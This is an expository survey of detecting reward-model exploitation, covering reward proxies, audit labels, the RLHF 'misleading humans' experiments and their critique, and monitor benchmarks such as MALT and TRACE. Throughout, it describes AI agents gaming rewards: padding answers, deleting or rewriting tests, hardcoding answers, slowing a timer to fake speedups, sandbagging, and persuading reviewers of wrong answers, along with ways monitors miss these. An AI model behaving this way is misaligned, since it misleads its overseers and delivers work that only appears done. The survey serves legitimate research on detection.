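# Scaling human audit labels to detect reward-model exploitation in AI outputs

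## Reward proxies, their exploitation, and what an audit label records

Reward hacking happens when an AI system raises its measured score without doing the task that the score stands for. Designers can seldom measure the task itself, because no formula captures "a helpful answer" or "a sound repair to this program". Developers therefore train the system on a reward proxy, a number that a computer can easily calculate for every output. Training reinforces whatever earns a high number, which is usually better work but sometimes a shortcut, known generally as exploitation.

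An expert who reads an output carefully can often tell a shortcut from honest work. But even a small academic training run can produce more than 75,000 responses, and no team of experts will read them all. Researchers therefore build detectors, procedures that extend a small number of expert verdicts to a large collection of outputs. How far the verdicts can be extended depends on what the experts recorded and what the proxy rewarded.

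### How a proxy enters training

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more responses. The proxy scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats without a separate check of whether the responses are good. The proxies that matter most for detection are learned reward models, language models used as judges, and automatic tests.

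A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked, usually, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes, with the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two responses a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted chance that a person prefers a is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy on these scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, write the quantity to maximise as

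E[ R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Here R(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the policy π has drifted from the model π₀ that training started from. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀, which limits how much it can exploit errors in the score but does not correct them.

Padding is the classic way to exploit a reward model. Longer responses are over-represented among those that annotators choose, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on school-level maths questions, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the short correct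 answer over the wrong one, but it chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one at a high rate. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter this bias, overcorrected and penalised the padded answers. Padding therefore exploits only some reward models, and a detector that learns from one of them to flag long answers may be wrong about another.

A judge is a language model that grades outputs according to instructions. Developers use judges where no simple rule can check an answer. Formatting is a common exploit, as bullet points and headings can raise the grade of a repetitive summary, but there are cruder ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges degenerate "answers" to 471 maths problems, along with the reference solutions. One judge, which other researchers had fine-tuned to verify answers, accepted "{" alone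 as correct on 63% of the problems and "Thought process:" alone on 61%.

Automatic tests run a program and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. If a coding agent can edit files, changing the tests may be easier than fixing the program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". They also found subtler methods, such as code that checks for a test's exact inputs and returns the expected values, or an object that compares as equal to anything.

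A flaw in a proxy is harmless until the policy produces outputs that exploit it. Lyu and colleagues defined a degenerate pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs in which exploitation took hold, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, while the pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Exploitation also depended on difficulty, appearing in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. This is consistent with their algorithm, which compares eight responses to the same prompt and rewards each relative to the group. An exploit scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group mean if it is the only response accepted, but only about 0.35 above if it is one of seven accepted.

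The models were small, and the researchers had planted the patterns in the policy by fine-tuning because it almost never produced them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses). But the mechanism is general enough to suggest that auditors should look first at tasks where honest success is rare.

### Why the score cannot settle the matter

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) defines proxy gaming using two functions. J(y) is the proxy score of an output y, and H(y) is its value on the true objective, for instance human preference. Proxy gaming is a systematic rise in the average proxy score, E[J(y)], without a corresponding rise in E[H(y)]. Training is designed to raise J, so a rise in J alone can't distinguish real improvement from gaming. That requires H, which nobody can compute at scale.

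In the same work, a judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive text with added bullet points and headings, and 8.1 to a clear, concise summary. Human raters gave them 5.1 and 7.9. Any threshold that flags the exploitative text for its high judge score either flags the summary too or relies on a difference of 0.1 points, which carries no information. Beigi and colleagues likewise conclude that genuine and exploitative responses can both get high scores from reward models, so a detector needs other evidence.

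That evidence is not always on the surface either. A lone brace is easy to spot once someone has thought of it, but the exploits in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of policies trained against judges on school-level maths, were ordinary wrong solutions that the judges accepted. These solutions have no odd string or formatting to search for, so someone has to check the mathematics.

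Theorists disagree on how bad an outcome must be to count as "hacking". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which depends only on the proxy and true reward functions. The pair is hackable if the two functions rank some two policies in opposite orders. Suppose an owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values each room equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the pair is hackable. If the owner rewards the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

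The definition is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is always hackable unless it is constant or equivalent to the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) objects that almost every realistic proxy then fails, including useful ones. It instead starts from a base policy, an ordinary pattern of behaviour under which the proxy and the true reward correlate, and defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. A policy whose proxy score rises sharply while its real quality stays flat is therefore not hacking under this definition, though it is under that of Akter and colleagues. Their broader definition seems more useful to someone who is paying for improvements and not getting them.

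These definitions all describe policies or averages, so a reviewer can't apply them directly to a single output. The reviewer can instead ask whether the output earned its score by means that serve the task. Lyu and colleagues counted an output as exploitation if it matched a known pattern and the judge accepted it even though a reliable answer checker marked it wrong. This rule works for maths problems with known integer answers, but most tasks have no such checker, so a person has to decide.

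### What the reviewer writes down

An audit label records an expert's finding on whether one output exploits the proxy. Producing one takes a lot of work because the reviewer must understand the task, work out what an honest attempt would look like, and trace how the output got its score. For an agent that has run commands for hours, this means reading a long record. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, assembled 10,919 such records in a dataset called MALT. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, and the dataset contains only 103 examples of models reward hacking without a prompt to misbehave.

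One way to avoid most of this expense is to use tests that a model can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so any pass could be labeled a cheat without a reviewer. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of altered short programming puzzles. This method gives clean labels only for tasks that someone has deliberately broken. It cannot label the outputs of an ordinary training run, where most tests are correct and models usually pass them without cheating.

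A label of "exploitative" or "honest" reflects several decisions, including how much the reviewer was shown. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, while playing a word-guessing game, reads the answer from a file and then makes up a plausible series of guesses. A reviewer who sees only the guesses will call the game honest, but one who sees the whole transcript, including the command that opened the file, will not. Labels based on outputs can therefore disagree with labels based on transcripts, even when neither reviewer has made a mistake.

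Reviewers also need a rule on where exploitation begins, including whether a failed attempt counts. METR uses the label "hardcoded solution" for a program that contains the answers to known problems. It keeps this label separate from its main reward-hacking label, reasoning that users may care less about hardcoded answers than about a model that bypasses the scoring. RH-Detect reuses the label from METR's data but counts it as reward hacking. A detector that ignores hardcoded answers would therefore be correct on those cases under METR's main label but would miss reward hacking under RH-Detect's scheme.

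Akter and colleagues had three experts review each language-model output and accepted a label when at least two agreed. Agreement was good (Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 to 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the label is the same whether the vote was two-to-one or unanimous, so a detector trained on those labels can't learn which cases the experts found hard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends that researchers state their unit of analysis and their rule for deciding what counts as an exploit. Without both, a reader can't tell whether two reported rates measure the same thing.

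### From a few reviews to a detector

Most attempts to scale audit labels follow the same steps. Researchers select some outputs, have experts review them, extend the labels to unreviewed outputs, check the extended labels against new reviews, and set a threshold above which the detector flags an output. The methods differ mainly in how they extend the labels. Some prompt a language model to imitate the reviewer, while others compare new outputs with reviewed ones or measure how unusual an output is.

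Because exploitation is often rare, a random sample of outputs may contain hardly any examples, so METR searched for suspicious cases using abnormally high scores, keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and automated classification. This method finds examples efficiently, but it favours exploits that resemble what the searchers had in mind. METR also warns that the share of positive labels in its data does not indicate how often the behaviour occurs.

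The fresh reviews should be blind, meaning the reviewer does not know what the automatic procedure decided. Lyu and colleagues audited their answer checker this way on 200 responses. The checker matched the human verdict on 195, and in all five disagreements the answer was correct but not in the required box. They report 99.7% agreement rather than 97.5% because they sampled some kinds of response more heavily than others and weighted each kind by its true size. A small audit can support a claim about a large collection only if the auditors record how they drew the sample.

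Thresholds do not transfer well between judges or environments. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets a separate one for each judge in each environment, because different judges use different parts of a 0-to-10 scale. Quan and colleagues show that with a single cut-off at the midpoint of the scale, one language model wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest outputs and another 35.3%.

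### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose experts have reviewed 1,000 outputs and found 100 exploitative, and a detector has flagged 125. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Exploitative | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of exploitative outputs that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of honest outputs that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are exploitative (80 of 125, or 64%). Precision matters most to a reviewer who works through the flags, and it drops as exploitation becomes rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

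Moving the threshold to reduce false positives makes the detector miss more exploitative transcripts, and vice versa. Akter and colleagues pick the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.71 in the table). METR fixes the false positive rate at 5% and reports how many exploitative transcripts the detector then catches, which suits a team that knows how many false alarms it has time to read.

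AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random exploitative output above a random honest one, with ties counted as half. For example, if two exploitative outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one exploitative and one honest output. The exploitative output scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is what random scoring would achieve on average.

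AUROC depends on which pairs are compared. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares only attempts at the same programming problem and then averages over problems, so a detector can't raise its score merely by recognising which problems are prone to cheating. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a usable threshold. METR's best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but at a 5% false positive rate the best ones still missed between a tenth and a fifth of the transcripts they were meant to catch.

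## Whether optimisation misleads the reviewers: the question-answering and programming experiments

A detector trained on audit labels also learns the expert reviewers' mistakes. If those mistakes are random, more labels will mostly average them out. The mistakes do more damage if training steers the policy towards outputs that reviewers misjudge, because the labels are then least reliable on the cases the detector is meant to find. RLHF could plausibly have this effect. The reward model imitates human judgement, so a policy that finds a weakness in the reward model may also have found one in human judgement.

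Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct test of this idea with human reviewers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had come close in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, published two months earlier. They trained a model on school-level maths, rewarding only correct answers, and gave contractors 45 seconds to check each solution. The solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately than solutions from before training. That training did not reward the model for gaining approval, whereas Wen and colleagues used rewards that stood in for approval and tested whether the model learned to gain it with wrong answers.

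### The original experiments

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each question had two possible answers. The policy, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. Wen and colleagues trained it separately against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' responses.

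The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study of how people check code. Reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs in training for passing the two easiest APPS tests.

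In the main study, 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
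|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate because they count an approval as a "positive". In an audit for exploitation, a wrong output that the reviewer accepts is a miss. They calculated this column only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise.

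Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, and under the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports this alongside the 9.4-point rise in approval. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the reviewers in the two reading settings and for 90% in programming, so the increase did not come from a few gullible reviewers. The programming reviewers spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. With only ten of them, though, the programming result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

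The reviewers' written comments help explain the errors. Before training, the reading model's arguments often contradicted themselves, for instance by defending answer A and then concluding B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and supported by invented statistics or selective quotation. The trained programming model's code had more tangled control flow and fewer helper functions, so reviewers gave up following the logic and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of APPS tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

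Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled reviewers far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. That is hard to reconcile with the maths experiment, where training on correctness alone made reviewers worse at judging solutions. But 45 seconds is very little time to read a long, garbled solution, and people can misjudge an output because it is unreadable as well as because it is persuasive.

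The researchers then tried an automatic detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier probe had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets a null result of this kind only as a failure to transfer between tasks, not as evidence that the model holds no internal signal. Even on that interpretation, a detector's success on planted misbehaviour is weak evidence that it will catch misbehaviour that emerges in training.

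### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. They reran the published code for QuALITY with the general reward model and got the same pattern, with the proxy score rising and accuracy falling somewhat. But their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published starting model answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

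Chandna and colleagues found the likely cause in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 can take 4,096. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. The policy therefore seldom had enough information to determine the right answer, and the reward model could not check it, so the main thing left to reward was how plausible an argument sounded.

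For the corrected run, they gave both models the full story. This required a longer context, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take 128,000 tokens. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to mark each quotation as verified or unverified against the story. The proxy score rose, and so did accuracy, from 49% to 72%. This reversed the original result on this task, where accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

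Because the corrected run changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues did another run with the new model and prompts but with the stories cut and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the simulated reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must have contributed. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they lacked the resources to test the two changes separately.

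Chandna and colleagues also read the code for the task-specific reward model and found that the story was missing there too, but they did not retrain with it. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense, unreadable code. They evaluated the starting model but ran no reinforcement learning. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off descriptions and the token limit explained most of the programming effect.

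Chandna and colleagues recruited no human reviewers in any setting, so nobody knows whether people would be better or worse at judging the corrected model's remaining wrong answers than the starting model's. They argue that a policy must broadly exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. That may be true of learned persuasion, but Kirchner and colleagues' contractors became less accurate even though there was no reward model to exploit.

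*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They describe their work as a "model organism", a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study the consequences. They write that the flawed rewards were part of the design, but that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. They withheld the passage to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source, and they say truncation is common in popular training software, even if the richest laboratories can avoid it. One commenter objected that neither he nor the researchers citing the work had understood it as a model organism.

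The commenter has a point, because the original paper contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that induce bad behaviour on purpose. The paper did disclose a little more than its critics acknowledge, since an appendix table lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so few readers could have worked out the design.

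Human reviewers working under time limits did accept many more wrong outputs after the model was trained. The critique undermines the inference that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and probably the estimated size of the effect on reading questions. Auditors can learn from the flaw that reviewers deserve less trust when the training reward was computed without the evidence needed to check an answer. The critique affects the programming result less, though that result comes from ten students.

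### Later measurements of reviewers' errors

Later studies have mostly measured other parts of the problem. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* is the closest to Wen and colleagues' comparison, but its reviewers are language models. After policies trained against a judge, the false positive rate was 0.47 to 0.54 for the strongest judge and 0.76 to 0.99 for the others. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) did not count evaluators' mistakes, but it found that RLHF increased both their satisfaction and the use of misleading language, such as weasel words and unsupported claims.

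Several experiments show how often people miss errors even when nobody has optimised the outputs against them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Even after spotting a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. An audit that records only final ratings would therefore miss some of the problems its experts noticed.

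A model's explanations can mislead reviewers further. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers users judged correct were actually wrong. It was 41.9% when users saw the model's reasoning, 43.6% when they saw a summary of it, and lowest when they saw points both for and against the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict noticed fewer flaws in its reasoning. A more orderly layout may not solve this, since the 50 participants in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) tended to prefer formats that carried their own risks, including false alarms on correct reasoning. Reviewers of an agent's transcript still need the record of what it did, but they have reason to be wary of the agent's explanations for its actions.

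Workload may matter as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human review comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use, so AI authorship can't fully explain the decline. Fewer comments also need not mean more missed bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that developers followed AI-written changes with a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, but also with a new feature 4.8 points more often. These developers seem to have been busier in general, although the study could not trace fixes to the changes that made them necessary.

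### Why agreement between reviewers is not accuracy

Most audits have no answer key, so researchers report how often reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 outputs as exploitative, and 6 outputs are flagged by both.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First reviewer passes | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

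They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 outputs, or 92%. That sounds excellent, but a reviewer who passed everything without reading it would agree with either of them on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged outputs at their usual rate but independently of the other. Both would flag an output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, which means the reviewers achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The reviewer who passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

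Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. If two reviewers flag exactly the same 10 exploitative outputs and both miss another 10, they have missed half of the exploitation, but their kappa is still 1. A detector trained on their labels would learn that the 10 missed outputs are honest.

The programming experiment contains evidence of such a blind spot. Reviewers' verdicts correlated 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the truth. If their errors were independent, their verdicts would correlate only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24 with each other. The much higher figure suggests that they made the same mistakes, probably because they wrote similar simple tests. A third student with the same habits would have produced more agreement without catching many more faulty programs.

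Language models can catch mistakes that human reviewers miss. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 theorems into a language that a computer can check, and reviewed the translations by hand. Language models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the mathematicians confirmed and fixed. Human checks of machine labels matter too. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), an audit that used a language model as the second reader gave kappas of 0.94 to 1.00 for one set of runs, while a human audit of a broader sample matched the automatic labels on only 80 of 97 outputs. The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but near-perfect agreement between machines was a poor guide to how often a person would agree.

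## Reviewed transcripts as a test of language-model monitors: MALT, TRACE and HackBench

A monitor is a language model that reads an output or a transcript and judges whether it is exploitative. A team can run a monitor on thousands of transcripts without training it on any audit labels, but the team needs labels to find out how often the monitor is wrong.

Three datasets provide labelled transcripts for such tests. METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE (Testing Reward Anomalies in Code Environments), a set of transcripts written entirely by a language model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench, which combines natural exploits with exploits that a language model inserted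 into real transcripts.

| | MALT | TRACE | HackBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative transcripts | 98 natural | 268 synthetic | 41 natural, 128 with an inserted exploit |
| Reviewed honest transcripts | 1,014 | 249 | None |
| The monitor's task | Score a transcript from 0 to 10 | Flag exploitative transcripts, singly or in groups | List the exploitative commands |
| Best result | AUROC 0.96 | Macro F1 63% | F1 65% |

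The best results use different measures, so they do not show which dataset is hardest. They also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the transcripts.

### How METR chose what to review

An agent that cheats on METR's tasks can make the measurement of its ability meaningless. METR's staff had begun using monitors to catch cheating but had no labelled transcripts to test the monitors on. MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Of the 2,690 that people reviewed, 1,014 were honest, and 1,505 came from runs in which METR had told a model to misbehave, for instance by sabotaging its task. The other 171 contain behaviour of interest that nobody had asked for, such as giving up early or hardcoding answers. METR counts 103 examples of reward hacking among these 171, but they come from 98 transcripts because five carry both of its reward-hacking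 labels.

In one of these, METR asked an agent to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. The agent skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model, which guaranteed that the "trained" model would differ very little from it. In another, the instructions prohibited training on handwritten responses, but the agent wrote its own responses, including an answer about the capital of France.

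METR labels attempts whether or not they succeed, because for many of these behaviours it is unclear what would count as success. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a study of monitors, does the same on the grounds that a monitor's job is to flag the attempt. Labelling attempts suits a team that wants to know how its agents behave, but finding out which training rewards are wrong requires a separate label for success.

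METR's searches by score, keyword and automated classification each miss different exploits. Searching for abnormal scores finds exploits that worked too well, but misses those that produced a believable score. Searching for keywords such as "exploit" and "fast path" mostly finds agents that describe what they are doing. Model-assisted classification can find more, but only behaviour that the model flags as suspicious.

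Because of these gaps, METR warns that its data cannot show how common exploitation is. To estimate prevalence from a sample, researchers need to know how likely each transcript was to be selected. The chances can differ, because researchers can count a transcript that had a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten transcripts. But nobody knows the chance that METR's search would find a given exploit. An exploit that had a normal score, contained no keyword and was not flagged by the classifier had a chance close to zero, and weighting cannot correct for cases that never enter the sample.

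The unreviewed transcripts may well contain more exploits than the reviewed ones. METR presumes that 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are benign but expects about 6% of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. That is roughly five times the number of confirmed natural cases of reward hacking, though some of the 490 presumably show other behaviour, such as giving up early.

METR based the 6% on its reviewed transcripts without showing the calculation, but its published counts allow a rough check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 reviewed honest transcripts. They also produced 65 reviewed transcripts with some label for unwanted behaviour, which is about 6% of the combined 1,053. Only 27 of the 65 have a reward-hacking label, or about 2.6% of the 1,053. At that rate, the unreviewed transcripts would include about 210 cases of reward hacking, still twice as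 many as the reviewers confirmed.

Even that figure assumes that the unreviewed transcripts resemble the reviewed ones, but the two sets come from different models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 of the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts. Most of the others came from older systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and earlier versions of Claude, which may have cheated more or less often. METR avoided this problem by testing its monitors only on reviewed transcripts. Training a detector on the unreviewed transcripts as honest examples could teach it to pass hundreds of bad ones.

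### METR's prompted monitor

METR's monitor is a general-purpose language model with a fixed prompt. METR splits each transcript into chunks and puts the first five messages, which describe the task, in front of every chunk. The model scores each chunk from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating) and gives a reason. The prompt lists examples of cheating, such as changing the scoring script, rewriting tests and skipping the computation that the task requires. It also lists examples of what is not cheating, such as adding new tests or using approximations that the instructions allow.

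GPT-5 was the best monitor, with an AUROC of 0.96. At METR's fixed false positive rate of 5%, the best true positive rate was 0.87. At these rates, a monitor would raise about 85 correct flags and 51 false alarms on the reviewed set. But if only 1% of 10,000 transcripts were exploitative, it would raise 87 correct flags and 495 false alarms, and staff would have to read almost seven transcripts for each exploit they found.

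With so few positives, the estimates are imprecise. For o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, METR puts the AUROC between 0.79 and 0.89. For a true positive rate of 0.87 measured on 98 transcripts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.94. That interval may be too narrow, because it assumes that the 98 transcripts are independent, but 44 of them came from OpenAI's o3 and several may show the same trick on the same task.

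The exploitative and honest transcripts also differ in ways unrelated to cheating, such as which model produced them. Only one of the 1,014 reviewed honest transcripts came from o3, so METR's false positive rate is based almost entirely on Claude models. One transcript is too few to estimate how often the monitor would wrongly flag an honest run by o3.

The two groups also differ in whether the transcripts include the agent's reasoning. By METR's counts, 53 of the 98 exploitative transcripts have no reasoning, compared with 2 of the 1,014 honest ones. A rule that flagged every transcript without reasoning would catch 54% of the exploitative transcripts at a false positive rate of 0.2%. Its AUROC would be about 0.77, even though it uses no information about what the agent did.

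METR did not train its monitors on MALT, so they could not have learned this rule from it. Hiding the agents' reasoning also made little difference to how well the monitors detected reward hacking, although METR had few suitable transcripts for the comparison. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's commands and code, which the monitor can still read. But a detector trained on MALT could easily learn the rule, and it would then score very well on MALT and poorly on transcripts from other systems.

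### What METR's monitors got wrong

The monitors sometimes missed blatant exploits. One agent had to speed up a piece of code, which the scoring program then timed. The agent replaced the clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so the code would appear a thousand times faster than it was. The agent called this a "tiny 'performance trick'" in a code comment that also mentioned the scorer. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had improved the code legitimately, without "mocking timers".

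The monitor missed this even though METR's prompt specifically mentions monkeypatching (replacing part of a program while it runs), which is exactly what the agent did. The monitor also gave a confident, specific explanation for its wrong verdict, so a reviewer who read only that explanation would have had no reason to open the transcript.

METR's monitors were also poorly calibrated, in that they rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, though GPT-5 did better than the others. Intermediate scores matter because they let a team choose how many false alarms to accept. Suppose a monitor gives 10 to 3% of honest transcripts and 0 to the rest. A team that can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest transcripts has no usable threshold, because even the highest one flags 3%. METR tried asking for several yes-or-no votes and using the share of yes votes as the score, but this cost more and worked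 no better in early tests.

METR's main results test how well monitors distinguish reward hacking from entirely benign runs. Performance fell when METR added transcripts with other labels, such as those where the agent gave up, because the monitors tended to flag these too. Any real collection contains such transcripts, so a team using these monitors should expect more false alarms than the main results suggest.

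*Hacking or Just Failing?* uses a more demanding comparison. It measures AUROC only between exploit attempts and matched honest failures, and it caps the false alarm rate on honest failures at 20%. An agent that fails honestly may have tried odd workarounds and edited many files, so its transcript can look more like cheating than a smooth success does.

METR did little to tune the prompt and used the same one for every model, which it suspects is why the Claude monitors did poorly. Better prompts and stronger models could well reduce the errors. But in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, its monitors failed to flag a few obvious cases that staff found by other means. The agents in MALT had no particular reason to hide what they were doing, and METR warns that agents that learned to conceal an exploit could be much harder to catch.

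### TRACE: transcripts written by a model

Natural exploits are scarce and cover few types, so Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI made their own. They listed 54 ways to exploit a programming task, from deleting failed tests to padding code with comments to make it look thorough. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 look up real incidents of each kind and write a complete conversation around one, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tool outputs. They told it to make the exploits subtle enough that a reader would have to follow several turns to notice them. For the honest transcripts, the model wrote similar conversations in which the agent did the work properly.

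This method produces many kinds of exploit quickly. However, Claude Opus 4.5 also invented the tool outputs, so none of the exploits raised an actual score. A TRACE label therefore shows only that a text depicts exploitation, and is weaker evidence about the exploits that training produces.

Automatic validators chose which transcripts went to human reviewers by checking each one for realism and for whether a reader could detect the exploit. Three software engineers then independently judged each transcript they were sent. They accepted about 81%, leaving the 517 in the dataset. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for the type of exploit and 0.78 for whether there was an exploit at all. On average, the engineers rated the difficulty of detection at 2.5 out of 5, between "a few minutes" and "approximately 15 minutes" of work.

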